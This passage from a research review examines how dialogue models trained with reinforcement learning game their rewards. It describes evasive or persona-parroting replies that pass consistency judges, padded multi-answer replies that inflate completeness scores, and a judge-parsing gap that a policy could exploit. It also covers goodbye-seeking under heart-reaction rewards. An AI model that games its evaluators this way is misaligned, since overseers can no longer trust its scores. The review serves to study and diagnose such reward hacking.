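Human raters preferred the policies trained on the full reward. Song and colleagues had five judges rate 100 replies per model. A reply got 0 if it was irrelevant, ungrammatical or contradicted the persona, 1 if it responded to the message but was uninformative, and 2 if it was relevant and informative. Their trained model gave 43.6% uninformative replies and 38.4% informative ones, compared with 48.2% and 29.4% for a very similar network trained only by imitation. This is direct evidence against evasion, but only for the full reward, since the judges didn't rate the version trained on consistency alone.

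Song and colleagues did not measure copying of persona facts. The policy seems unlikely to have overused them on average, because only 19% of its replies entailed a persona fact, compared with 48% of the human replies in PersonaChat. The researchers also asked people to rate consistency, but the raters labelled most replies neutral and the comparison was not significant.

Mesgar and colleagues started from a stronger model, based on the original GPT. Seven judges labelled 100 replies from before the training and 100 from after it. The share of consistent replies rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, while contradictory replies fell from 17.7% to 14.0% and neutral ones from 38.6% to 33.3%. Ratings for coherence, grammar and lack of repetition rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. On the automatic measure, entailed pairs rose from 11.1% to 14.8% while contradictory pairs hardly changed (1.82% to 1.75%), so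 nearly all the gain came from the model saying more about the persona.

They measured repeated words within a reply, which fell from 9% to 7%, but not variety across replies. They argue that the replies were as informative as human ones and not biased towards repeating persona facts, citing a rise in word overlap with human replies from 17.1 to 17.8 on a scale of 100. This small increase is weak evidence for either claim. When its partner mentioned cooking, one trained policy replied that it loved to cook and had two dogs. The dogs were in the persona but were irrelevant to the conversation.

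### Offline training and persona fixation

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without a live classifier. In *offline* reinforcement learning the policy writes nothing during training and learns from existing replies with rewards attached. They matched Welleck and colleagues' human labels to PersonaChat, which gave about 42,000 replies with a reward $r$ of +1 for entailment or −1 for contradiction. The update for a reply $y$ in context $x$ is

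$$w\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The weight $w$ corrects for the fact that people, not the policy, wrote the replies. Shea and Yu compared two choices. The first, GOLD, sets $w$ to the policy's own probability for the reply. Their own method, VaRMI, does the same for contradictory replies but sets $w = 1$ for entailing ones, which makes the updates less noisy.

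They added no fluency term, since people had written all the training replies. They also removed the neutral replies because their reward would be zero. As a result, every reinforced reply restated a persona fact, and the policy got no examples of when to leave the persona out.

The starting model was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, in its 3-billion-parameter version. In a test where it had to rank 31 possible replies, its first choice was contradictory 30.6% of the time before training, 19.9% after GOLD and 20.3% after VaRMI. The share of neutral first choices fell from 13.3% to 5.4% and 4.4%. Ninety people then chatted with the models, 30 with each, and gave scores out of 5:

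| Model | Persona consistency | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

The groups were small, and GOLD's gain in consistency is the only statistically significant improvement in these raw scores. But the most consistent model had the lowest quality score, and the users' comments suggest why. Several complained that the GOLD bot ignored what they had said and talked about its persona instead, and some found the conversation almost scripted. One GOLD bot played a Catholic nurse who loves pizza. Asked how often it went to confession, it replied, "Every time i eat pizza." Another, asked what there was to do in Florida, said that there were a lot of drama books to read. Such replies are formulaic and evasive because they give a persona fact instead of an answer.

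Shea and Yu did not measure variety, informativeness or copying, so the evidence for this fixation consists of the comments and a few published conversations. They conclude that the best level of consistency may be closer to VaRMI's than to GOLD's, since people rarely reveal their whole persona in a seven-turn chat.

They also report that online training like Song and colleagues' brought no significant gain, but this was a weak test. They left out the naturalness term because they understood it to reduce consistency, but adding it in Song and colleagues' experiments increased entailment and reduced contradiction. They also used a classifier trained on general text instead of dialogue.

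### Generic replies from imitation training

Dialogue models gave generic replies before anyone trained them for consistency. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, reported that models trained by imitation tend to say things like "I don't know" whatever the input. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies resemble one another, while interesting ones vary. If ten people in a hundred answer "What did you do today?" with "Not much" and the other ninety each say something different, the most likely reply is "Not much". The same bias affects word choice. In the 2019 unlikelihood experiments, Li and colleagues found that a set of common words made up 40% of human usage but 49% of the output of a model trained by imitation.

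Imitation can also make a model neglect its persona. In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame the training objective, which rewards predicting the next word but not reflecting the persona. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on PersonaChat by imitation, without a consistency reward, human ratings for coherence rose from 1.59 to 2.27 out of 3, but ratings for persona consistency fell from 1.55 to 1.14.

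Their remedy trains the model to prefer the human reply over one that the model wrote without seeing the persona. Persona consistency rose to 2.27, and a measure of word variety was also higher than with plain imitation. In their published example, the conversation partner mentions living in Florida among lots of doctors. GPT-2 originally replied that it loved Florida. After the training, GPT-2 and two other models all said they loved Florida and had a dog named Pedro. Both annotators gave all three replies full marks for persona consistency.

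A generic reply after consistency training therefore does not by itself prove reward hacking, since the model may have learned it from imitation. Ideally, an evaluator would compare the model's replies with its replies from before consistency training and with those of a copy that had the same amount of extra training without the consistency reward.

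## Persona simulators trained on an LLM judge's consistency score

Abdulhai and colleagues ran the largest experiment with an LLM-judged consistency reward and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. Training raised the consistency score in all three roles they tested: chat partner, student and patient. They published much less about how the trained models talk, so most of the evidence on evasive and formulaic speech is indirect.

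Part of the motivation for training consistent simulators came from earlier work on training AI teachers. The teacher could easily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, which led to reward hacking. A simulated student that kept to one learning style would prevent this form of reward hacking.

### Training and testing

For each role, three small models without consistency training (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B) generated 1,200 conversations of 10 to 60 lines, or about 39,000 lines in total. The chat partners had life stories from a set of 100 synthetic personas. Each student had one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories or through trial and error. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of the 100 patients, drawing on clinical literature.

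The SFT stage trained the Llama policy to imitate these conversations, including those by the other two models. PPO then ran for about ten hours. For comparison, the researchers also followed SFT with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), an offline method that uses lines labelled as desirable or undesirable. They tested the trained versions on 40 new conversations with ten personas. The table gives the average prompt-to-line score, which is the share of lines that the judge found consistent with the persona:

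| Role | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

In the chat role, SFT accounts for 0.361 of the 0.362 gain. When PPO started, 98% of lines already passed, so the policy had very few failures to learn from. The effect of the reward is much clearer for students and patients, where SFT left the score unchanged or lowered it, and PPO then raised it by 0.17 and 0.34. Any damage from the consistency reward should therefore be easiest to find in those two roles.

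Abdulhai and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but their scores imply a larger reduction. The share of lines that the judge flagged as inconsistent fell by 95% for chat partners, 97% for students and 72% for patients. The 55% figure seems to come from the chat-partner role, where the consistency score rose by 58.5%.

KTO made the simulated students and patients less consistent than SFT alone did, even though its labels came from the consistency scores. The researchers don't explain why. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore doesn't reliably raise the score, and the choice of algorithm matters a good deal.

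The gain from PPO mostly persisted in longer conversations. As conversations grew from 10 to 60 lines, the untrained patient's score fell from 0.738 to 0.571, while the PPO-trained patient's fell from 0.953 to 0.877. Students and chat partners trained with PPO stayed at 0.97 or above at every length. These figures are rough because the 40 conversations were spread over four lengths, with about ten at each.

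The untrained chat partner scored higher in longer conversations, from 0.488 at 10 lines to 0.714 at 60. This is unexpected if models drift in long conversations. The conversation with Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin, points to one possible explanation. The judge flags only his first two lines and passes the vaguer ones that follow. If other conversations follow the same pattern, longer ones score higher because a larger share of their lines is vague.

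### Gaps in the evaluation

The judge that supplied the reward also produced the scores in the table, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would score as well as one that had become more faithful to its persona. A held-out judge, one not used in training, could help distinguish the two policies.

The test conversations also reused existing personas. The policy had probably trained on the same ones, and if so, the scores don't show how it would handle a new character.

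Abdulhai and colleagues say they calculated all three consistency scores for the trained models, but they published only the prompt-to-line score, the one they trained on. The Q&A score would have been especially useful, because if it fell while the prompt-to-line score rose, the policy had probably learned to produce safe lines that expressed less of its persona.

The starting model is also unclear. It is Llama 3.1 8B in the main text but the older Llama 3 8B in the appendix's training details. If the appendix is right, some of the difference between the trained and untrained models is not due to training. The comparison between SFT and PPO would not be affected, because both would start from the same model.

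### What the policy may have learned from imitation

After SFT, the chat policy scored 0.980, higher than any of the three models it had imitated (Llama 0.619, Gemma 0.871 and Mistral 0.955). This may be because imitation training tends to favour the most common replies. Friendly remarks about nature or community appear in many conversations and suit almost any of the chat personas, so a model that relied on them would rarely contradict anything.

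The conversation with Anaís, the social work student, may be an example of what the policy imitated. The researchers print it with their description of the training data, so its near-identical lines almost certainly predate training on the reward. They don't mention removing repetitive conversations before SFT, so the policy may well have learned from others like it.

In the patient role, by contrast, SFT scored 0.561, lower than all three source models (0.657, 0.665 and 0.863). Generic replies may fit patients less well, since a cheerful remark that suits most chat partners clashes with depression or grief. Without sample lines from the SFT models, this remains a guess.

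The chat result is therefore weak evidence that rewarding consistency makes dialogue formulaic. If the trained chat partner repeats itself, the repetition probably began before PPO. For simulated patients, the reward could change the policy's output much more.

### Richness and stability

Abdulhai and colleagues suspect "a tradeoff between generation richness and stability". Untrained Llama scored well below Mistral in the chat role, which they attribute to Llama's more diverse dialogue. They judged diversity by reading the conversations and give no measure of it, such as distinct-n or self-BLEU.

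The pattern doesn't hold for students, where Llama had the richer dialogue and was also more consistent, scoring 0.824 to Mistral's 0.728. Two larger models scored higher still as chat partners on a sample of 30 conversations. Qwen3 32B scored 0.989 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.974, although Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge and so scored its own lines. Larger models may be able to stay in character without becoming bland, but nobody checked how varied these conversations were.

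A firm link between richness and low scores in untrained models would show that bland lines are one way to get a high score, but not that training removes richness. Whether PPO leads to bland lines depends on how easily the policy can learn to make specific claims that the judge scores as consistent.

The most direct evidence on how the trained models talk comes from ratings by GPT-4o mini, which had played no part in the reward. It rated ten conversations per role on a five-point scale for qualities such as relevance and engagement. The researchers converted the ratings to percentages and published 13 of them, including these:

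| Quality | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Coherence | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Persona quality | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Relevance | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Variety of strategy | 68% | 70% | 50% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |

The simulated patients, whose score PPO had raised the most, did worst on nearly every quality. They scored 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity, as one would expect from a policy that says little and gives much the same reply whatever the therapist asks. They scored only 65% for persona quality, although the training judge had rated 90% of their lines consistent. The two judges assessed different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the training judge was wrong, but it suggests that a simulated patient can rarely contradict itself and still be unconvincing.

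These ratings can't show that training caused the problem, because the researchers published no ratings for the untrained model or the SFT version. Many of the patients are also supposed to be guarded or avoidant, so a rater looking for informative replies may give them low scores for playing the part well. The number of conversations is small, and perhaps smaller than the ten the researchers state. All the percentages are multiples of four for chat partners and multiples of five for students and patients. On a five-point scale, that would fit averages over five conversations for chat partners and four for the others better than averages over ten.

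### Patients who open up

The sample conversation with Henry, the construction manager who avoids talking about his feelings, shows how the score can favour evasion. The therapist model has instructions to push gently past surface-level answers. Henry deflects four times, for example by dismissing "therapy-nonsense" and worrying about his work, and the judge passes all four lines. He then admits he is afraid people will find out he is not as put together as he pretends to be. The judge fails this line because it is too vulnerable for someone who masks his emotions.

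The verdict is reasonable if Henry is supposed to stay exactly as his persona describes him. But a therapist's questions are meant to get past that kind of deflection, and a patient who never opens up is of little use for training therapists. Henry's conversation, like the others, seems to predate consistency training. If PPO used similar verdicts, it would have trained the policy to deflect rather than open up.

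Alex, the technician with imposter syndrome, illustrates a tendency towards formulaic replies. In his first line to pass, he says he finds compliments hard to accept because he feels he has just been lucky. This nearly restates his persona, which describes him as attributing his success to luck and avoiding praise. The patient model is instructed not to repeat its background explicitly, but the prompt-to-line score does not penalize it for doing so.

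Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They describe their approach as a narrow and static view of identity that may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective. They point out that people change their minds, and that natural variation is an important sign of realism in counselling and open-ended conversation. They hope to allow for characters who develop, and suggest that training on all three consistency scores together might work better than training on one. Adding the other two would not help Henry much, because the line-to-line score could also penalise his admission as a conflict with his earlier denials.

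### Evidence against broader damage

The strongest evidence that the trained model kept its general abilities comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to single instructions with those of a reference model. The PPO-trained model won 22.49% of comparisons after adjusting for length (21.84% without the adjustment), against a length-adjusted 22.92% for the untrained Llama. Its answers were about 3% longer on average, so training did not make its answers shorter in general.

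But the benchmark involves no persona and no conversation partner. A policy can learn to write vague lines in character and still give full answers to ordinary instructions, because the two kinds of prompt look quite different. The researchers also report results for only one trained model, without stating which of the three roles it had learned. If it was the chat partner, PPO had hardly changed its consistency score.

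They also point to the high ratings chat partners and students gave for clarity and coherence. These ratings are evidence against one kind of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce strange or garbled text that the judge happens to score highly. They are much weaker evidence against evasion, because an answer like "I had a happy childhood, and home means a lot to me" is clear and coherent but leaves out where Ruth grew up.

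According to Abdulhai and colleagues, human ratings of the trained models' conversations confirm the gains in consistency. Thirty of the 75 questions in their human study used lines from trained models, ten for each role, but the published results give no separate figures for them. High ratings for these lines would show that the policy had learned more than how to raise the judge's score. They would not rule out evasion or repetition, because the raters assessed only consistency. The study would have been more informative if the raters had also judged whether each line answered the question and whether it repeated earlier ones.

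### How well the judge agrees with people

The human study was mainly meant to validate the judge. Thirty people read a persona, the conversation so far and one new line, then rated the line's consistency from 1 to 6. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. For the prompt-to-line score, the judge's verdicts matched the human ratings 75% of the time on chat partners, 90% on students and 88% on patients.

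These percentages need a correction for chance, because two raters who pass nearly every line will usually agree. Fleiss' kappa makes this correction. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount that chance alone would produce. The averages in the text of the study differ from the ones in its tables:

| Comparison | Measure | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with people | Agreement | 76.73% | 80.03% |
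| Judge with people | Fleiss' kappa | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| People with one another | Agreement | 69.16% | 72.91% |
| People with one another | Fleiss' kappa | 0.063 | 0.303 |

The project page repeats the figures from the text. Both versions put the judge ahead of the human raters, which Abdulhai and colleagues take as a sign of the judge's reliability. But a kappa of 0.303 means that people agree to some extent about what counts as consistent, while 0.063 means that they hardly agree more than chance would predict, so there is no clear human standard for a judge to meet.

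The tables also give a puzzling pair of figures for Q&A consistency in the chat role, 49.6% agreement between judge and people and a kappa of 0.504. If raters agree on fewer than half of a set of yes-or-no verdicts, their Fleiss' kappa can't be above zero. The percentage and the kappa must therefore come from different calculations, and the researchers don't explain how they differ.

The tables also cast doubt on the claim that the prompt-to-line score is closest to human intuition. Averaged over the three roles, the line-to-line score agreed with people more often (91% against 84%) and had a higher kappa (0.62 against 0.55). A better argument for the prompt-to-line score is that it takes less compute.

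Unlike the prompt-to-line judge, the human raters saw the conversation, so they could notice when a line dodged a question. But the instruction to rate consistency gave them no particular reason to mark such a line down.

For reward hacking, how often the judge passes lines that people reject matters more than the total number of disagreements. The researchers do not report this rate separately. They also do not report how often the judge agrees with people on lines from trained models, which would show whether agreement fell as the policy adapted to the judge.

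### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

The published samples include the judge's explanation for each verdict. In the five-line conversations with the three students, 7 of the 15 verdicts don't match their explanations. Six of these are the verdicts on Zeus and Napoleon described earlier. In the seventh, the judge fails a line from the student who prefers to study alone, even though its explanation is favorable. The judge agreed with people better on students than on any other role, so these samples may not be typical.

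Some of the errors may come from the software that reads the verdicts. Two of the judge's explanations for students end without a YES or a NO, and the printed scores count both lines as consistent, even though the judge had just described one of them, a line about Napoleon, as a contradiction. If the training software worked the same way, a policy could earn reward by writing lines that lead the judge to leave out its verdict. Nothing suggests that the trained models did this, but asking the judge again when a verdict is missing would be a simple way to prevent it.

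In the published code, YES means that a line contradicts the persona, but in all 15 patient verdicts it means that the line agrees with the persona, and the printed scores treat it that way. The team presumably gave the judge a different, unpublished instruction for patients. Its absence is unfortunate because PPO made the biggest difference in the patient role.

The trained students' score of 0.994 is hard to reconcile with a judge that fails good lines at random. The judge flagged only about one line in 170, compared with one in six before training. Either the judge rarely failed good lines to begin with, or the policy learned to write lines that avoid such errors. The latter would be adaptation to the judge, though not necessarily a harmful one. A student might avoid errors by expressing its learning style more plainly, or by giving the same kind of stock reply in every lesson. The paper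 includes no conversation identified as a trained model's, so readers can't tell which happened.

### An independent interview

Kim and colleagues ran the nearest thing to an outside replication. They tested a model from this project, which they called "Consistent LLM", by giving it ten personas and asking each one 50 questions. The first ten questions covered basics such as year of birth and education. The rest followed up on earlier answers and asked for specific names, places and dates. A Gemini model that had no part in the original training then assessed the answers.

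The model rarely contradicted itself, but it gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns. Kim and colleagues report that its replies were often entirely irrelevant to the question. Its contradictions were rare because it gave the interviewer little that could conflict, as the worry about reward hacking predicts.

The same pattern appears when the interviewers check answers against the web. No claim the model confirmed turned out to be false, but only 18% of its turns contained a claim the interviewers could look up, compared with 51% for people. When the interviewers asked the model to confirm that a search result matched what it had mentioned, it failed to confirm 69% of its claims, compared with 18% for people. The calculation excludes unconfirmed claims, so the perfect record covers only a small part of what the model said.

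Consistent LLM was not reliably consistent either. At the end of the interview, Kim and colleagues repeated the ten basic questions while the first answers were still in the model's context. Its answers matched 14% of the time, compared with 94% for people. In a new session without the earlier conversation, 31% matched. Some mismatches may be irrelevant replies that differ without conflicting. But the researchers also describe serious changes in basic facts, such as a birth year that moves from 1999 to 1944, among the three systems that did worst on this test, including Consistent LLM.

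Deeper questioning seems to have made the model less forthcoming. In a smaller experiment, the interviewers kept to one topic for the whole session. For Edna, the only Consistent LLM persona tested, the combined score for answering and avoiding contradiction fell from 0.47 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the topic. Kim and colleagues count Consistent LLM among the models that withdraw under such questioning, while some others keep answering and start to contradict themselves. They caution that one persona per system is too few to support general conclusions.

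The interview does not prove that consistency training made the model evasive, because Kim and colleagues did not interview the untrained Llama model or the SFT version for comparison. They also don't state which trained version they used. Most of the other systems in their test ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model. A 50-question interrogation is also very different from the short chats, lessons and therapy sessions in the training data.

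The results for OpenCharacter, another fine-tuned model in the same test, are a further reason for caution. It learned from synthetic persona dialogues instead of a consistency reward, and it gave substantive answers in only 11% of turns. It also contradicted itself far more often, in 46% of turns. Fine-tuning on synthetic dialogue may therefore be enough to make a small model bad at answering questions, while the consistency reward may mainly affect how often it contradicts itself. Running the same interview on the Llama model before training, after SFT and after PPO would do much to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the reward.

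Other researchers have since trained simulated users on how well they pass for real people, instead of on consistency. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), an LLM judge sees a real user's earlier messages and two possible next replies, one by the user and one by the policy. The judge rates which reply the user wrote on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher ratings favour the policy's. The reward stops rising at 5, because a policy that seems much more human than the real user has probably found a weakness in the judge. Evasive replies get no automatic advantage from this reward. If the user named a town and the policy replied that home means a lot to it, the judge would have a good reason to pick the user's reply.

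## Conversational training on other judge scores

Adding a claim to a reply can never raise its score with a judge that checks only for contradictions. Most other conversation scores reward what a reply contains, so they encourage models to say more rather than less. In experiments so far, training on these scores has mostly made replies too long and too eager, although one chatbot trained with a reward based on users' reactions learned to end conversations early.

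### Predicting what a person says next

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. They used DailyDialog, a set of short two-person dialogues written by people, and cut each one at every turn to get 76,052 training examples. The speakers have no personas, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model stays in character.

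For each example the policy wrote 16 replies, and GRPO compared their rewards. The judge, another copy of the same Qwen model, compared each reply with the line the person had written and gave it two scores from 0 to 1. *Semantic similarity* measures whether the reply has the same meaning and intent as the real line, and *information completeness* measures whether it preserves all the relevant information. The reward was the sum of the two scores. One version of the policy wrote its reasoning before replying, and another replied directly.

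| Training | Judge reward at the end | Log-probability of the real line | Comparisons won against the real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | none |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | none |
| Imitation of real lines (SFT) | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real lines, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities must be averages per token (a word or part of a word), because the log-probability of a whole line would be much lower. On that reading, the policy typically gave each token of the real line a probability of 2.8% before training. Training on the judge's scores lowered this to 1.2% without reasoning and to less than 0.004% with reasoning.

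The human comparisons clearly show that the training made the replies worse. The fall in likelihood doesn't prove this, because a policy that always gave one excellent reply would also give a low probability to everything else a person might say. For the comparisons, two annotators read 100 conversations per model, each with the model's line and the real one in random order, and chose the more appropriate line. The untrained model won more than a third of these comparisons, and the judge-trained models won none.

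Gandhi and colleagues describe several tricks the policies learned. Some replies were far too long, reaffirmed details of the conversation or asked needless clarifying questions. Others repeated recent turns word for word, or used parentheses to fit several possible lines into one. In the published examples, the policy without reasoning produces a long monologue full of side issues, and the policy with reasoning is excessively polite and keeps affirming what its partner said. The researchers tried different scoring criteria, filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

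These replies fail by saying too much, but they can still be formulaic or evasive, because repeated affirmations are stock phrases and a needless question can replace an answer. Gandhi and colleagues didn't count how often each trick occurred.

### Why the replies grew

A completeness score measures how much of the real reply's information appears in the model's reply. Extra text may add a match and can't remove one. In one test conversation, a speaker's cat has run away and the speaker still hopes she will return. The real reply was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" The policy can't see that reply when it writes its own, but it can improve its chances of matching it by expressing hope, offering sympathy, asking about the cat and asking about other pets, all at once. The lines in parentheses are a crude version of this strategy.

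Suppose that each claim or question in a reply has a 10% chance of matching a given point in the real line, independently of the others. The expected completeness of a reply with $n$ of them is then

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

The table compares this with the earlier example of a consistency judge that flags each claim with 5% probability. Both sets of numbers are illustrative.

| Claims in the reply | Chance of passing the consistency judge | Expected completeness |
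|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The same algorithm would shorten replies under one score and lengthen them under the other. Adding the two scores wouldn't necessarily produce replies of a natural length either. With these numbers, the sum is highest at about 13 claims, far more than most people put in one line of conversation.

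The similarity score should have discouraged rambling replies, since a long monologue doesn't mean the same as a short remark. But a total of 1.8 is possible only if the policy averaged at least 0.8 on each score. It seems unlikely that a small model could guess a stranger's next remark that well, especially when annotators preferred the real line every time. The judge probably scored the replies' similarity too high. The experiment therefore seems to have had both an incomplete score, which ignored length, and judge errors.

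Gandhi and colleagues also considered scoring style and intentionality, which might have penalized unnatural replies. They dropped both because even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated weakly with human ratings (0.35 and 0.34), compared with correlations above 0.5 for similarity and completeness. This was a reasonable way to choose criteria, but the resulting reward measured only content.

The KL penalty was also weak. Its coefficient is 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix. Even at the larger value, a 0.1 difference in reward can multiply a reply's odds by about 22,000 under the optimal policy.

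Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the checklists that judges use to mark medical and scientific answers. Most marks are for including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format, and few depend on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can earn these marks by listing facts without checking them, adding standard disclaimers and writing long, heavily formatted answers. In their experiments, scores for including things rose sharply during training, while scores for avoiding things stayed flat or fell. A consistency score that only penalises contradictions has the opposite imbalance.

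### Training on the likelihood of real replies

Developers can avoid the judge by training the policy to maximise $\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is what the person actually said next. If the policy doesn't reason before predicting $y$, this is ordinary SFT on human dialogue.

Writing more doesn't help the policy here, because the training measures only the probability it gives to the person's words, not its own output. Overusing a stock phrase also makes the policy do worse. If people answer "Not much" 10% of the time, the policy does best by giving that answer a probability of 10%. A higher probability would leave too little for the other things people say.

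Reasoning makes the calculation harder, since the same line can follow from many different trains of thought. Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning $z$ as a hidden variable and maximise a lower bound on the log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

For each conversation, the policy writes 16 trains of thought. Training makes the person's actual line more likely after each of them, and reinforces the trains of thought that gave that line a higher probability than the group's average. Training therefore rewards reasoning only if it helps predict what the person said.

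This version had a higher log-probability than SFT (−1.24 versus −1.72). Its lead in the human comparisons was about five verdicts out of 200, too few to show a real difference. Both versions did clearly better than the untrained model. Reasoning made the policy worse when the judge supplied the reward, so whether it helped depended on what the training rewarded.

Some weaknesses of imitation remain. In the conversation about the lost cat, the SFT model asked "Do you know where she went?", which the speaker had already answered. The version with reasoning expressed sympathy and mentioned a cat of its own. These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often either model gave generic replies.

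The method also needs a real next line for every training example. PersonaChat has such lines for the characters its crowdworkers played, but none exist for an invented persona like Ruth the nurse, so a developer would have to write her dialogue or use a judge instead.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes a more limited role for the judge. It compares seven language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models assigned far higher probability to their own output than to human dialogue, while the original models assigned nearly equal probability to both. In the "tandem" method, an original model writes several lines and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. The tuned model may still prefer bland lines, but choosing from $N$ candidates can't make any line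 more than $N$ times as likely as it was, a limit that reinforcement learning with a weak penalty lacks. The tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity in the study.

### Simulated users who have to cover a task

Developers who test AI assistants need simulated users who mention everything a task requires and still sound like people. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate such users. Part of its reward is *coverage*, the share of the task's sub-goals that an LLM judge finds in the simulated user's messages.

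Coverage is a kind of completeness score, and it is easy to game. The policy can put the whole task into its first message or simply paraphrase the list of sub-goals. To prevent this, Gul and colleagues gave the policy a vaguer description of the task than the judge had, so a paraphrase of that description would miss many of the details. They combined coverage with three other terms:

$$R = Q\,(C + N + T)$$

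$C$ is coverage. $Q$ is 0 if the policy copies the task description, repeats one of its earlier messages word for word, or starts to speak as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. $T$ is a small bonus if the policy ends the conversation after covering every sub-goal, or a penalty if it ends the conversation sooner.

$N$ is 1 if the conversation passes as natural and 0 if it doesn't. That verdict comes from a *discriminator*, a small classifier trained to distinguish real users' messages from the policy's. In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the policy reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the policy's recent and older conversations. They also tried LLM judges in its place:

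| Source of the naturalness reward | Coverage | Conversations that pass as natural |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% |
| None | 90.4% | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 91.6% | 14.0% |
| LLM judge, choosing between real and simulated | 92.8% | 24.5% |
| Retrained discriminator | 88.0% | 71.8% |

Without a naturalness reward, training raised coverage but made the conversations much less natural. Rewarding naturalness as scored by an LLM judge made them even less natural. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness is a property of a whole body of conversations, which a judge can't infer from instructions or a few examples.

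The figure of 71.8% is generous, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors gives it at least a 50% chance of being human. The final model's average score was lower than that of the model before reinforcement learning on a detector trained on its own output (9.4% against 25.3%) and on a general one (36.1% against 50.7%). It was higher only on the commercial detector Pangram (59.2% against 50.7%). The policy's output probably still had patterns that a specialised detector could find.

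The study also measured empty replies directly. The share of the simulated user's messages that mentioned none of the sub-goals fell from 18.6% before reinforcement learning to 4.3% afterwards, compared with 6.9% for real users. The number of words per sub-goal rose only from 54 to 59, although real users needed just 34. A reward for content can therefore reduce empty messages without adding much padding. Repetition should also be compared with a human baseline, because a third of real users' messages only repeated information they had already given, and the trained policy did this equally often.

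Coverage may not need its own reward if the discriminator is given the task. When the researchers removed the coverage and termination rewards, coverage stayed at 89.8%, presumably because real users cover their tasks and the discriminator had learned that pattern. But the policy then ended only 30% of its conversations properly.

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) used discriminators to train simulated users of a mental health chatbot, a task much closer to the simulated patients of the consistency study. They began with supervised fine-tuning on real sessions, but adding more data eventually made the simulator repetitive. Distinct-2 within a session fell from 0.782 to 0.728 as the number of training sessions rose from 40,000 to 160,000, compared with 0.872 for real users.

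The team then ran three more rounds of training. In each round, a new discriminator identified the two messages that most gave away a simulated session. The simulator wrote eight alternatives to each message and was trained to prefer the most convincing one to a less convincing one. Distinct-2 recovered to 0.841. Team members, who knew the simulators' habits, could pick out the real session from a pair 67% of the time before these rounds and 55% after them, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 pairs per simulator, the improvement is suggestive at best, but it fits the recovery in Distinct-2.

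Zhu and colleagues argue that training in rounds prevents reward hacking, because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of optimizing a live score. But discriminators reward resemblance to real users, so in persona dialogue they may not penalize a natural-sounding line that contradicts the persona.

### Needless goodbyes and stock openings

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, often as a friendly way to close a conversation. A reward model learned to predict these hearts, and the researchers added its score to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on the public:

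| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

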